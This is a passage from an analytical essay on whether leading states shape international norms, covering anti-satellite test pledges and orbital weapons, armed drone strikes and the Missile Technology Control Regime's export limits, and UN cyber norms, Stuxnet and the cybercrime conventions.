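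Canada joined the pledge in May 2022 and New Zealand in July, followed by Germany and Japan in September and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). That December the General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Many of the 155 have not made the pledge themselves. A South Korean diplomat, quoted by SpaceNews in 2023, said those states needed time to review what it would mean at home. But by October 2026 still only about three dozen states had made the pledge.

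Russia had tried something similar in the early 2000s, when it promised not to be the first to deploy offensive weapons in space. About thirty states, most of them friendly to Moscow, later made the same promise, but the United States did not. Each side's pledge has mainly attracted its own partners. The Lowy Institute article suggests, plausibly, that this is because each side proposes binding limits only where it would give up little it values.

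No state is known to have run a destructive direct-ascent test since the Russian one, so the pledge may restrain even states that refuse to make it. The evidence is too thin to show this. Four such events took place in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021, or about 0.27 a year. At that rate, about 1.2 more would be expected between April 2022 and December 2026. If tests come at random, the chance of seeing none in that time is about 29 per cent even if the pledge has no effect. China and Russia also have less reason to test again because they have already shown that their missiles work.

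As of 2026, no administration has withdrawn the pledge, but Congress never made it law, and a president could drop it at any time. In July 2026 American diplomats gave a United Nations working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space. According to the Lowy Institute article, none of them mentioned the pledge. Some other governments at the July session wanted a legally binding test ban. Others thought a ban on tests alone would be too narrow because it would not cover weapons in orbit or the development and use of anti-satellite missiles.

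### Weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", the first time any American official had acknowledged this. The government did not say what the weapons do, how many there are or when it launched them, as West notes in *U.S. Weapons in Orbit* (2026). Some independent analysts suspect that they are jammers, which would fit American concern about debris.

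In late October China fired a projectile from a satellite called Shiyan-33 at a missile launched from Earth (The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, 2026). It is not clear whether the projectile hit. The commander of American forces in the Pacific confirmed on 5 December that China had used a weapon from space. His remarks did not make clear whether the missile was a target or a means of disguising the test (Altman, *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, 2026). Sources cited in an earlier report said the test left no dangerous field of debris (Trevithick and Altman, *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, 2026).

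As far as anyone outside the two governments can tell, neither the American weapons nor the Chinese test broke the Outer Space Treaty or the 2022 pledge. But China did test the kind of weapon that its own draft treaty would keep out of orbit. Asked about the Chinese test, Trump replied, "We test weapons in space. We're leading in space right now." The dates give little support to the idea that China was copying the United States. China launched Shiyan-33 in March 2026, six months before Meink's announcement. Golden Dome was public by then, but China had probably been working on such a weapon for longer than the fourteen months between Trump's order and the launch. The two countries may have wanted the same capability independently.

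### Satellite exports

The United States had much more control over who could buy its satellites, at least at first. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American companies helped investigate the failure. A congressional committee concluded that such help could improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites onto the list of military goods, and from March 1999 exporters needed State Department licences for satellites, their parts and many technical discussions. The licensing requirement covered sales to close allies as well as to China.

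A French-led manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, designed a communications satellite without parts that needed an American military licence, and China launched several of them from 2005. European companies advertised the absence of American parts. China also built more of its own satellites and began exporting them, starting with one for Nigeria in 2007. American manufacturers lost much of their market share and blamed the licensing rules. The collapse of the telecommunications boom and better European products also hurt them, so the rules can't account for the whole loss.

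Washington kept some influence through components. In 2013 the State Department penalised an American company for selling controlled parts without the right licences. Some of those parts had ended up in the supposedly unrestricted French satellites, and Thales Alenia Space discontinued the line. But by then the US government had decided that the controls went too far. A 2012 study by the Pentagon and the State Department found that most communications satellites could safely leave the military list. Congress allowed the change in January 2013, and new rules took effect in 2014. The ban on sales to China remained, and in 2024 Washington eased controls further for its allies.

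No other major supplier adopted rules as strict as those of 1999. Rockets are a partial exception, because suppliers coordinate sales of missile technology through the Missile Technology Control Regime.

### What the leaders obtained

The norm allowing satellites to fly over other countries is the clearest success for a leading state so far, although the Soviet Union, which launched the first satellite, established it by accident and the United States benefited. The norm lasted because the Soviet Union came to need the same freedom. The newer norm against destructive anti-satellite tests began with an American pledge and has spread widely, but only among states that had never conducted such a test.

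In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union, the two strongest space powers, secured a treaty whose arms-control terms prohibited military activities that neither much wanted to pursue. Since then the United States has blocked limits it disliked, helped somewhat by its rivals' preference for deciding by consensus, but it has not persuaded Russia, China or India to accept the limit it proposed.

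The satellite export rules show how quickly a supplier's control can weaken when others can make the product. Although the United States could refuse to sell, it could not stop the French from designing around its rules or the Chinese from building their own satellites. Of the limits that one side adopted first, the Soviet testing pause of the 1980s came closest to getting the main rival to follow, and that required Congress to pass a law against the president's wishes.

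## Armed drones: did American strikes and export limits set the terms for others?

Other governments took up drone strikes after the United States did, and several defended them with an argument American lawyers had also used. Very few adopted the limits American officials hoped would spread with that argument. The United States refused to sell large armed drones to most countries, and some of the buyers it turned away turned to China instead.

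### What Brennan predicted

The United States was the first large-scale user of armed drones. In his speech *The Efficacy and Ethics of U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy*, Brennan (2012), then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that American drone use was "establishing precedents that other nations may follow". He added that some of those nations would not share American interests or care as much about civilian lives. He argued that the United States had to use drones responsibly if it wanted other nations to do the same.

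The United States based its legal case for the strikes on the claim that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had started an armed conflict with al-Qaeda. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Congress had authorised force against those responsible for the attacks without limiting it to Afghanistan. But many of the targets were in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which had not attacked the United States. Brennan argued that a strike there was lawful if the country consented or was "unable or unwilling" to deal with the threat itself.

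The most disputed part of this is the idea that a conflict follows its fighters from country to country. The ICRC rejects that idea because it could turn the whole world into a battlefield, according to *Use of armed drones for targeted killings* (Callamard, 2020), a report by the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows a deliberate killing only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life.

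Brennan also described limits. Officials had to judge that a person posed a significant threat and that capture was not feasible, and they needed a high degree of confidence that they had the right person and would not hurt civilians. In *John Brennan's Speech*, Bellinger (2012), a former State Department legal adviser, noted that "significant" is a lower bar than "imminent", but expected the rules to help restrain other countries. In May 2013 Obama tightened the rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. A target now had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and officials needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured.

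These limits were policy, not law. Brennan said that his standards on identifying targets and protecting civilians went beyond what international law required on a typical battlefield. Another government or a later American president could therefore accept the whole American legal argument and ignore the limits. President Trump dropped the requirement of an imminent threat in 2017, President Biden restored much of Obama's system in 2022, and Trump loosened the rules again in 2025.

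*The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, an essay from Obama's presidency, raised the concern that American strikes would weaken the old norm against assassination, but it also reported the military writer Max Boot's view that other countries were unlikely to follow any American precedent.

### Who took the permission and who took the limits

Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, collected what governments had said about using force against armed groups in other countries without those countries' consent. Ten governments, including the United States, Britain, Turkey, Russia and Israel, had explicitly used the "unwilling or unable" argument at least once. Three more, including Iran, had relied on a similar argument. Six had rejected it, five of them in Latin America.

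The list is weak evidence that American drone strikes set a precedent, because it covers every kind of force and the argument is much older than the armed drone. American officials used it to defend the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, and they traced it back to 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada and burned an American boat that was supplying rebels. In 1995 a State Department spokesman used it to defend Turkey's operations against Kurdish fighters in Iraq. Russia made the argument against Georgia in September 2002, two months before the first American drone strike in Yemen.

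The United States was also not the first country to admit to killing people it had targeted by name. Israel openly acknowledged such a policy in late 2000, and the American ambassador there condemned it in July 2001. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that soldiers should arrest suspected terrorists rather than kill them when they could, seven years before Obama's guidance set a similar test. So the United States, the first large-scale user of armed drones, was partly following Israel in permitting these killings, and perhaps also in preferring arrest where possible.

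Britain is the clearest case of a state adopting both American-style drone strikes and the legal justification for them. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, before Parliament had approved military action there. The government told the Security Council that the strike was a necessary and proportionate act of self-defence. David Cameron, the prime minister, told Parliament that Khan had been planning attacks on Britain and that there was no other way to stop them. This reasoning closely resembles the American tests for such strikes. British crews flew American-made Reaper drones and worked alongside American forces, so American influence is likely. But Britain may not have needed much persuading, since it had already defended its burning of the American steamer Caroline in 1837 as self-defence.

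Pakistan first used an armed drone in 2015, against three people it called high-profile terrorists. They were on its own territory, so it didn't need another country's consent. Consent became an issue in January 2024, when Pakistan attacked separatists inside Iran with drones and rockets, two days after Iran attacked a militant group in Pakistan. Pakistan said that it had repeatedly warned Iran about the separatists and that Iran had done nothing. Pakistan had publicly protested for years against American strikes based on much the same reasoning.

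| State | Claimed a right to strike armed groups abroad without consent | Adopted limits like those of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, for a drone strike in 2015 | Partly, in its public case for that strike |
| Pakistan | In substance, in 2024 | None known |
| Turkey | Yes, from the 1990s | None known |
| Iran | Something close, from the 1990s | None known |
| Russia | Yes, from 2002 | None known |

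Turkey, Iran and Russia had all claimed the permission before American drone strikes became routine, so they can't have got the idea from those strikes. The strikes may have made the idea more respectable. After two decades in which the United States killed people this way and defended it in public, a government that did the same could expect fewer consequences. This is a weaker influence than Brennan had in mind, and it fits Lantis's judgement that American leaders had only some success in changing norms on killing by drone.

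The permission has not clearly become law either. At a United Nations meeting in 2021, Australia supported a broad version of it and Austria a narrower one, while China and Mexico rejected it, according to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025). Mexico has counted at least 78 times since 2021 that governments invoked the United Nations Charter's right of self-defence, more than in earlier years, though many of these cases did not involve drones.

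### What the United States did next

In January 2020 an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general, in Baghdad. Callamard calls this the first time a state used an armed drone against a senior official of another state in a third country. Obama's rules dealt with terrorist groups, but Soleimani commanded part of a national army. His killing therefore gave any government that wanted to kill a rival's officers a much closer precedent than the strikes on al-Qaeda had.

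The United States next extended its strikes to suspected criminals. On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs. Trump told Congress that the threat came from the "inability or unwillingness of some states in the region" to deal with it. The campaign was still going on more than a year later. Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reported an attack on 30 November 2026. Another on 5 December killed two people, bringing the death toll to at least 248, by an Associated Press count in Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). The military has used crewed aircraft as well as drones, and seldom says which carried out a strike.

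These attacks are very hard to reconcile with the 2013 limits. The US Coast Guard had stopped and searched such boats for decades, so capture was usually feasible, and a shipment of drugs is not an imminent attack in any ordinary sense. Just Security notes that the critics include a law professor who has argued for the "unwilling or unable" doctrine.

The United States has also claimed self-defence on a much larger scale. In a letter to the Security Council on 10 March 2026, described in McBrien (2026), *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*, it called its attack on Iran "necessary and proportionate". A war against a state is a separate issue from targeted killing, but the legal wording is nearly the same as Britain's in 2015.

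It is too early to know whether other governments will cite the boat strikes. But the strikes weaken Brennan's hope, because he had said that the United States could not expect other governments to do what it would not do itself, and Washington has since dropped its policy of restraint.

### The drones over Ukraine

Most of the drones in the war in Ukraine have little to do with American strikes or export limits. A Reaper costs tens of millions of dollars, and a crew may watch one man for days before firing. The small drones that both sides fly over the front cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and their pilots attack whatever soldier or vehicle they find, usually by crashing the drone into it. Neither side needs a list of named targets or an argument about a third country's consent, because the two states are openly at war.

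Other users offered better models for this kind of war. In 2017 Islamic State sent at least 82 drones against its enemies in Mosul within 24 hours, by a count that Callamard cites. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones and Israeli-made exploding drones against Armenian tanks and artillery in 2020. Since 2022 Russia has attacked Ukraine with the Iranian-designed Shahed, a long-range drone that explodes on impact. Russia has also sent modernised versions back to Iran, according to a Ukrainian diplomat quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The United States followed in December 2025, when its forces in the Middle East announced a squadron of cheap one-way attack drones based on the Shahed.

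By one count in Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, while the number of armed groups that had carried out a drone attack rose from six to 91. Obama's guidance is unlikely to have influenced these groups. People judge drone attacks by the older law of war. In 2025, for instance, a United Nations commission found that Russian drone pilots who hunted civilians around Kherson had committed crimes against humanity, and it did not need a norm specific to drones to reach that conclusion.

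### A missile agreement that caught aircraft

American officials had more direct control over who could buy their drones. They exercised it largely through the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export arrangement meant to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Talks began in 1983 among France, West Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States (Ford 2020, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*). Canada and Japan joined them in announcing the regime in April 1987, and it now has 35 members.

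The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest controls apply to any unmanned system that can carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres. Members promise a "strong presumption to deny" sales of these Category I systems and may never sell factories for making them. Each government still makes its own export decisions, and nobody can punish it for breaking the rules.

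The founders were thinking of missiles, but the definition also covered drones. In 1987 most drones were practice targets or short-range scouts, and a drone on a one-way flight is much like a cruise missile. The Reaper, which entered service twenty years later, returns after its mission like any other aircraft, but it fell under the strictest rule because it can carry far more than 500 kilograms.

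Washington applied that rule strictly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists only four countries that have received American Category I drones: Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Even France at one point needed American permission to arm its Reapers. According to the political science site Good Authority, Washington thought that holding back would keep armed drones from states that regularly abused human rights.

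### Who sold them instead

Iraq failed to complete a deal for American Predator drones and bought at least four Chinese drones in 2015. The United Arab Emirates also turned to China after talks over Predators failed, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*. China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it promised in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, and it says the models it exports fall just below the Category I threshold.

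*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), which presents the best-known study of how armed drones spread, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them by 2019. The full essay, reprinted in Al Majalla, adds that 11 of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones only to France in those years. Nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies when they first bought. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in this period.

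Turkey then overtook China in armed drone sales. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made about 45 of these sales (65%), China about 18 and the United States about six. The six countries that first acquired military drones in 2022 all bought Turkey's Bayraktar TB2.

### A declaration and two reinterpretations

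In October 2016 the Obama administration persuaded about fifty governments to sign a one-page, nonbinding declaration on the sale and use of armed drones. The signatories agreed that international law applies to armed drones, that exporters should consider how a buyer has behaved, and that governments should be open about their sales. China and Israel, then the most important sellers besides the United States, did not sign. The signatories meant the declaration as a first step towards fuller standards, but four years later Ford, an assistant secretary of state, described those standards as still under negotiation.

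The declaration contained little that signatories would find hard to accept, and it contained no rule on when a government may kill someone in another country. Such a rule would most obviously have applied to American strikes, and the United States was badly placed to write one because it wanted to keep its own freedom to strike.

Meanwhile American officials had started to see the missile regime as a handicap. In 2017 they began asking the other members to relax it for slower drones. The regime works by consensus, and after more than two years of meetings some members still refused. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would act alone and treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in the less sensitive category. Ford argued that this broke no promise, because a government can overcome a presumption for a good reason. That is a fair reading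 of the text, although the same reasoning would let any member exempt whatever it wanted to sell.

Biden kept the policy and, in January 2025, loosened the controls further for certain partners, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (2025). That September, the second Trump administration said it would review drone sales as it does sales of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an official told Reuters the aim was to make the United States "the premier drone provider". The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

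Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that exceptions for drones could help other governments justify exceptions for missiles. Some American analysts now welcome the spread of both to selected buyers. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the targeted proliferation of American missiles and drones "part of the solution".

### Did the limits lose the market or slow the spread?

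Horowitz and his co-authors argue that American export limits didn't keep armed drones from spreading, and mainly left democratic allies worse off than non-democracies. From 2015, American policy required buyers to respect the laws of war and human rights law and not to use drones for unlawful force against their own people. Chinese sellers required much less of their buyers, and Bassiri Tabrizi and Bronk, in *Armed Drones in the Middle East*, call China a "no-questions-asked exporter".

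This argument is convincing for Iraq and the Emirates, but less so for the market as a whole. The biggest seller, Turkey, has belonged to the missile regime since 1997. Its TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the 500-kilogram threshold for the regime's strictest rule, so Turkey could export it. An American company could have sold something similar if its government had agreed. CNAS found that the United States rarely exported armed drones even after it reinterpreted the regime's rules in 2020. The United States therefore probably lost more sales because of its own caution about armed drones, along with price and slow delivery, than because of the 500-kilogram threshold.

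American conditions probably wouldn't have made buyers behave much better, either. Saudi Arabia bought American aircraft and bombs on similar terms and killed many civilians with them in Yemen. The finding that non-democracies were eight times as likely to acquire armed drones doesn't show that American policy caused the difference, because many of them were fighting insurgents and may have wanted drones more.

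Supporters of the limits reply that they slowed the spread of armed drones. Ten years after the United States first fired a missile from a drone in war, only three countries had the weapon. Horowitz and his co-authors expected the spread to speed up once Washington began selling more freely, which implies that its refusals had been slowing it. But the limits explain only part of the delay, because China had no comparable drone ready to export for most of that decade. Once it did, buyers that Washington had refused found another supplier fairly quickly.

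American restraint probably delayed the spread of the largest drones the most. Besides the United States, the Congressional Research Service names only China and the United Arab Emirates as reported exporters of Category I drones, and an Emirati official denied that his country makes or exports any. For smaller armed drones, American restraint seems to have delayed some purchases by a few years and changed who sold them.

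### Killing, possession and sales

American strikes did not create the norm for drone use that Brennan hoped for. Other states claimed the same right to strike, several of them before the American strikes began, but only Britain came close to adopting the limits on it. That right is still disputed.

No treaty limits how many armed drones a state may own or what they may carry, and none is close. The United States didn't have to block one. Vaynman and Volpe, who put drones in their "dead zone" for arms control, would expect the lack of a treaty.

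Leading suppliers got the export regime they wanted in 1987, and for about twenty years it helped the United States keep large drones from most buyers. The United Nations restrictions on Iran used the regime's definitions. Britain accused Iran of breaking those restrictions by sending Shaheds to Russia, and Iran replied that it had never made anything they covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Urge UN Investigation of Iran Drone Sales*. By then Turkey was selling more armed drones than anyone else without leaving the regime, and the United States was reinterpreting the rules to catch up.

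## Cyber operations: can a leading state decide which rules get discussed?

In 1998 Russia asked the United Nations to consider limits on what it called information weapons. The United States, which most analysts regard as having the strongest cyber weapons, saw no need for a treaty and for several years cast the only vote against the yearly resolution on the subject. Governments have still discussed the subject for 28 years. The United States has had more influence over what they agreed to than over what they discussed, but the rules it proposed are voluntary and governments often ignore them.

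### Why it is hard to say who leads

A rival's cyber weapons are harder to observe than its submarines or missile silos, which governments can count and photograph. A cyber weapon is mostly code, plus knowledge of a flaw in someone else's software, and it may stop working once the software's maker learns of the flaw. States therefore have a strong reason to hide their cyber weapons. Victims may not notice an attack, and those who do often keep quiet.

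When a cyberattack comes to light, investigators look for clues in the attacker's code, servers and habits, but a careful attacker can fake some of these. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted clues pointing to North Korea. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility.

*Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable* (Mazanec, 2015) lists six major attacks between 2007 and 2013 but could name only a "suspected sponsor" for each. Mazanec linked the four attacks on civilian targets, such as banks and government websites, to Russia and Iran, and the two on military targets to Israel and the United States. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the best-hidden operations would not be on the list.

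It is not known which state first developed offensive cyber capabilities, but Russia was arguably the first to use disruptive attacks on a large scale, if it was behind those on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. The case that the United States has the strongest capabilities is based largely on budgets, leaked documents and a few exposed operations.

Secrecy also makes it hard for any state's practice to become law. Brazil told a United Nations meeting in July 2026 that a lack of formal protest against a state's behaviour does not amount to acceptance. Governments have said little about what they think the law requires. According to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), only 37 states have published a national position. Including states covered by the common positions of the European Union and the African Union brings the total to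 more than 100.

### What Stuxnet did

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company found a malicious program that became known as Stuxnet. It had spread to about 100,000 computers, partly on USB sticks, but did no damage to most of them. It targeted Siemens industrial controllers attached to equipment that matched the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium.

A centrifuge separates uranium by spinning extremely fast. Stuxnet raised the speed from the usual 1,064 turns a second to as many as 1,410 for about fifteen minutes, and some weeks later slowed the machines almost to a stop. Operators meanwhile saw normal readings, so they were likely to blame bad parts or their own mistakes.

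In late 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran admitted problems with only a limited number. American officials told *The New York Times* in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet and that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by eighteen months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka disputed the delay in 2013, pointing out that Iran's output of enriched uranium had grown over the period. International inspectors recorded a fall in working centrifuges from 4,920 in mid-2009 to 3,772 in early 2010, but did not establish why the machines had stopped. The remaining ones ran better. A delay of up to two years therefore looks doubtful, though Iran might have expanded faster without the attack.

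Mazanec expected Stuxnet's success to encourage more destructive weapons. The best evidence that it did comes from Iran. In August 2012, four months after a similar attack on Iran's own oil industry, attackers erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. An American intelligence memo from 2013, leaked by Edward Snowden, concluded that Iran had learned from the attacks it had suffered. The memo also described Iranian attacks on American banks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran thus used what it had learned to retaliate against its enemies and their partners, mostly by attacking civilian companies.

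Russia probably had less need of Stuxnet's example. The attacks on Estonia and Georgia came before anyone had discovered Stuxnet. In December 2015, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and they struck Kyiv's grid a year later. Stuxnet had shown that code could break machinery, but Russia was at war with Ukraine and had reason enough to attack its grid without that example. Stuxnet is hardly a legal precedent, since no government appears to have cited it to justify an attack and neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged it.

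American leaders have recently become less discreet about cyber operations. After US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". In July 2026, China told the United Nations that the taboo on cyber warfare had been "blatantly breached", but it did not name a culprit.

### From Russia's resolution to eleven norms

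Russia submitted its proposal to the United Nations in Lavrov's *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (1998). In it, Russia's foreign minister warned that an information weapon might have effects comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. Russia attached a draft resolution asking governments whether they should develop legal regimes "to prohibit the development, production or use" of the most dangerous kinds.

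Russia had softened this by the time it introduced the resolution a month later. The United Nations press release *Texts Address, Among Others, Information Security, Security Assurances to Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (1998) describes a question about legal regimes to "secure" global information systems, with no mention of prohibiting weapons. The final version referred only to international principles. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to *ICT security*, an account by the UN's disarmament office. Russia got the subject onto the agenda by giving up most of what it had first proposed.

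The United States argued that existing law was enough and that governments should concentrate on catching criminals and protecting networks. It also distrusted the term "information security", which Russia and China use to cover online content as well as the machines that carry it. A treaty on those terms might have helped governments justify censorship. From 2005 to 2008 the United States cast the only vote against Russia's yearly resolution but did not stop it. The Obama administration then changed course and joined the talks in earnest.

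Most of the work on cyber norms took place in small groups of government experts, who met in private and could report only by consensus. The first group failed to agree on a report in 2005, but later groups produced them in 2010, 2013 and 2015. The 2013 group, which included China, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. The 2015 group added eleven voluntary norms.

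Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, traced several passages of the GGE's 2015 report to the governments that wanted them. The GGE's report also contains a norm on securing the supply chain for computer products, which resembles part of a code of conduct that Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed in 2011.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not damage critical infrastructure or attack emergency response teams, and answer requests for help | United States | Voluntary norms in 2015 |
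| Back up public accusations against a state | Russia, at the last minute | In the 2015 report |
| Keep supply chains secure | Russia and China had a similar text in 2011 | Voluntary norm in 2015 |
| Confirm that the laws of war apply | United States and allies | Hinted at in 2015, stated in 2021, left out in 2025 |
| Negotiate a binding treaty | Russia and China | Still under discussion, with no negotiations |

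The infrastructure norm was the main American success, but Grigsby doubted that it added much. The UN Charter already prohibits the use of force, and each country defines critical infrastructure differently. The American list is so broad that it includes film studios. And the norm forbids only damage that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a state that considers its attack lawful can argue that the norm doesn't apply.

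The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015, the same day as the first attack on Ukraine's power grid. In *Global Cyber Security*, a review of the talks, the former Canadian diplomat Meyer (2026) judges that states have often broken the norms since, and points to the widespread planting of malware in rivals' power grids and water systems. American agencies accused China of this in 2024, which China denied, and *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had done it to Russia. These cases are less clearly violations than the attack on Ukraine, because the norm prohibits damaging infrastructure but does not mention preparing to damage it.

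### The dispute over existing law

The next group of experts broke up in 2017 without a report. The United States wanted the report to spell out how self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war apply to cyber operations. Cuba objected that this would let a state answer a cyberattack with military force, and Russia and China were also opposed. China had already blocked any reference to the laws of war in the 2013 report, arguing that it would legitimise armed conflict in cyberspace. The United States replies that these laws limit what armies may do in a war without making the war itself legitimate.

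In 2018 Russia responded by proposing a working group open to every UN member, while the United States proposed another small group of experts. The General Assembly approved both. In the committee vote, 109 states supported the Russian resolution, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, and 139 supported the American one. The UN has 193 members, so at least 55 must have voted for both, evidently because they cared more about holding talks than about which power's proposal won.

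In 2021 the two groups each reached consensus on a report, and the reports were largely compatible. A second open group then met for four years. France, Egypt and others wanted a permanent forum to help states carry out the existing norms, and Russia wanted one that could write new rules. In July 2025 the group agreed on a permanent body called the Global Mechanism, whose mandate covers both. Western governments did not get everything they wanted in the final bargaining. Digital Watch, which follows internet diplomacy, reported complaints that references to humanitarian law had disappeared while a minority's proposals for new conventions remained. Russia and its partners were disappointed too, because they had wanted more new norms.

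The first meeting of the Global Mechanism, in March 2026, ended without an agreed agenda after Russia and Iran asked for changes, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Members adopted an agenda in July. Its item on international law includes "possible future elaboration of additional legally binding obligations if appropriate", so the United States has not kept a treaty off the agenda.

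The United States has tried to keep the forum from discussing new binding rules. On 22 July its delegate said it would not support any text "suggesting new binding obligations are required", according to a United Nations transcript, and would not agree to a topic that others could use to start treaty talks. Because the forum works by consensus, its refusal is close to a veto, much like the one it has used against space treaties. The thematic groups due to meet on 7–11 December 2026 will discuss threats to critical infrastructure and help for states with few experts, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Both topics suit the American preference for applying existing rules.

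Other governments' views make it hard to give Washington all the credit. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the same day's debate, shows Russia, China, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela asking for new binding law. Algeria joined them later that day. South Korea, Israel and Ukraine opposed the idea, and Ireland called it premature. Kiribati, which had a delegation of three, said small states needed time to understand existing law before taking on a new treaty. Brazil thought existing law applied but that governments might eventually need more. France said the strongest supporters of a treaty were violating existing law.

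Russia answered that states can observe voluntary rules but can implement only binding ones. Its own failure to observe the voluntary rules weakens this argument. A binding treaty would also face the verification problem that led Vaynman and Volpe to put cyber weapons in their "dead zone", since inspectors could hardly search a country's computers for hidden code. The United States may therefore be blocking a treaty that would fail anyway.

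### The promise on commercial espionage

The United States has also sought rules directly from China, its main rival. For years American companies had complained that Chinese military hackers stole their designs and passed them to Chinese firms. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers, and in the summer of 2015 American officials disclosed that they were preparing sanctions. That September Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage.

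The promise did not cover ordinary spying. The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it gave up little, and it could still spy on governments and, for other purposes, on firms. China could also still take government records. Hackers widely believed to be Chinese had just taken the files of some 21.5 million people from the US personnel office. The idea still spread quickly. Britain obtained a similar promise from China in October, and the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, endorsed the rule in November.

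Network break-ins by suspected Chinese groups fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to FireEye, an American security company. But the drop began around mid-2014, and most of it came before the promise. FireEye thought the criminal charges, public exposure and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces had all contributed. Some of the work also moved from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were harder to detect, so part of the decline may not be real.

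The agreement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China was breaking it, and a month later the Justice Department charged two men with stealing data from dozens of companies on behalf of Chinese intelligence. China denied the accusations. By then relations had soured over trade, and China had less to gain from pleasing the United States. By threatening sanctions, the United States got the wording it wanted and perhaps two or three years of partial compliance.

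### Two conventions on cybercrime

Governments have found it easier to agree on treaties about cybercrime than on treaties about their own cyber operations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. The United States, Canada and Japan helped to write it. The about eighty states that have joined outlaw acts such as illegal access to computers and computer fraud, and help each other collect electronic evidence.

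Russia never joined the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, although it was a member of the Council until 2022. It objected mainly to a clause that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data consents. China and India also stayed out, and many developing countries were reluctant to join a treaty they had not helped write. In 2019 Russia used this discontent to win a General Assembly vote, 79 to 60 with 33 abstentions, to negotiate a new convention. The United States and EU member states voted against it.

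They then joined the negotiations and changed the result. Russia's 2021 draft included offences such as extremism, which a government could easily use against its critics. The final text, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024, largely follows Budapest in its core offences and adds offences for grooming children and sharing intimate pictures without consent. Iran asked for a vote to delete a human rights safeguard and lost 102 to 23. Civil liberties groups still object that the convention obliges states to share evidence on any serious crime, even one that does not involve computers.

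The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and in July 2026 Russia put the number of signatories at 78. The European Union and Britain signed in Hanoi, but the United States did not. The convention needs forty ratifications to take effect, so nobody can yet judge how well states will comply with it. Russia decided that there would be a UN convention, but much of its content came from an older text by European and American drafters.

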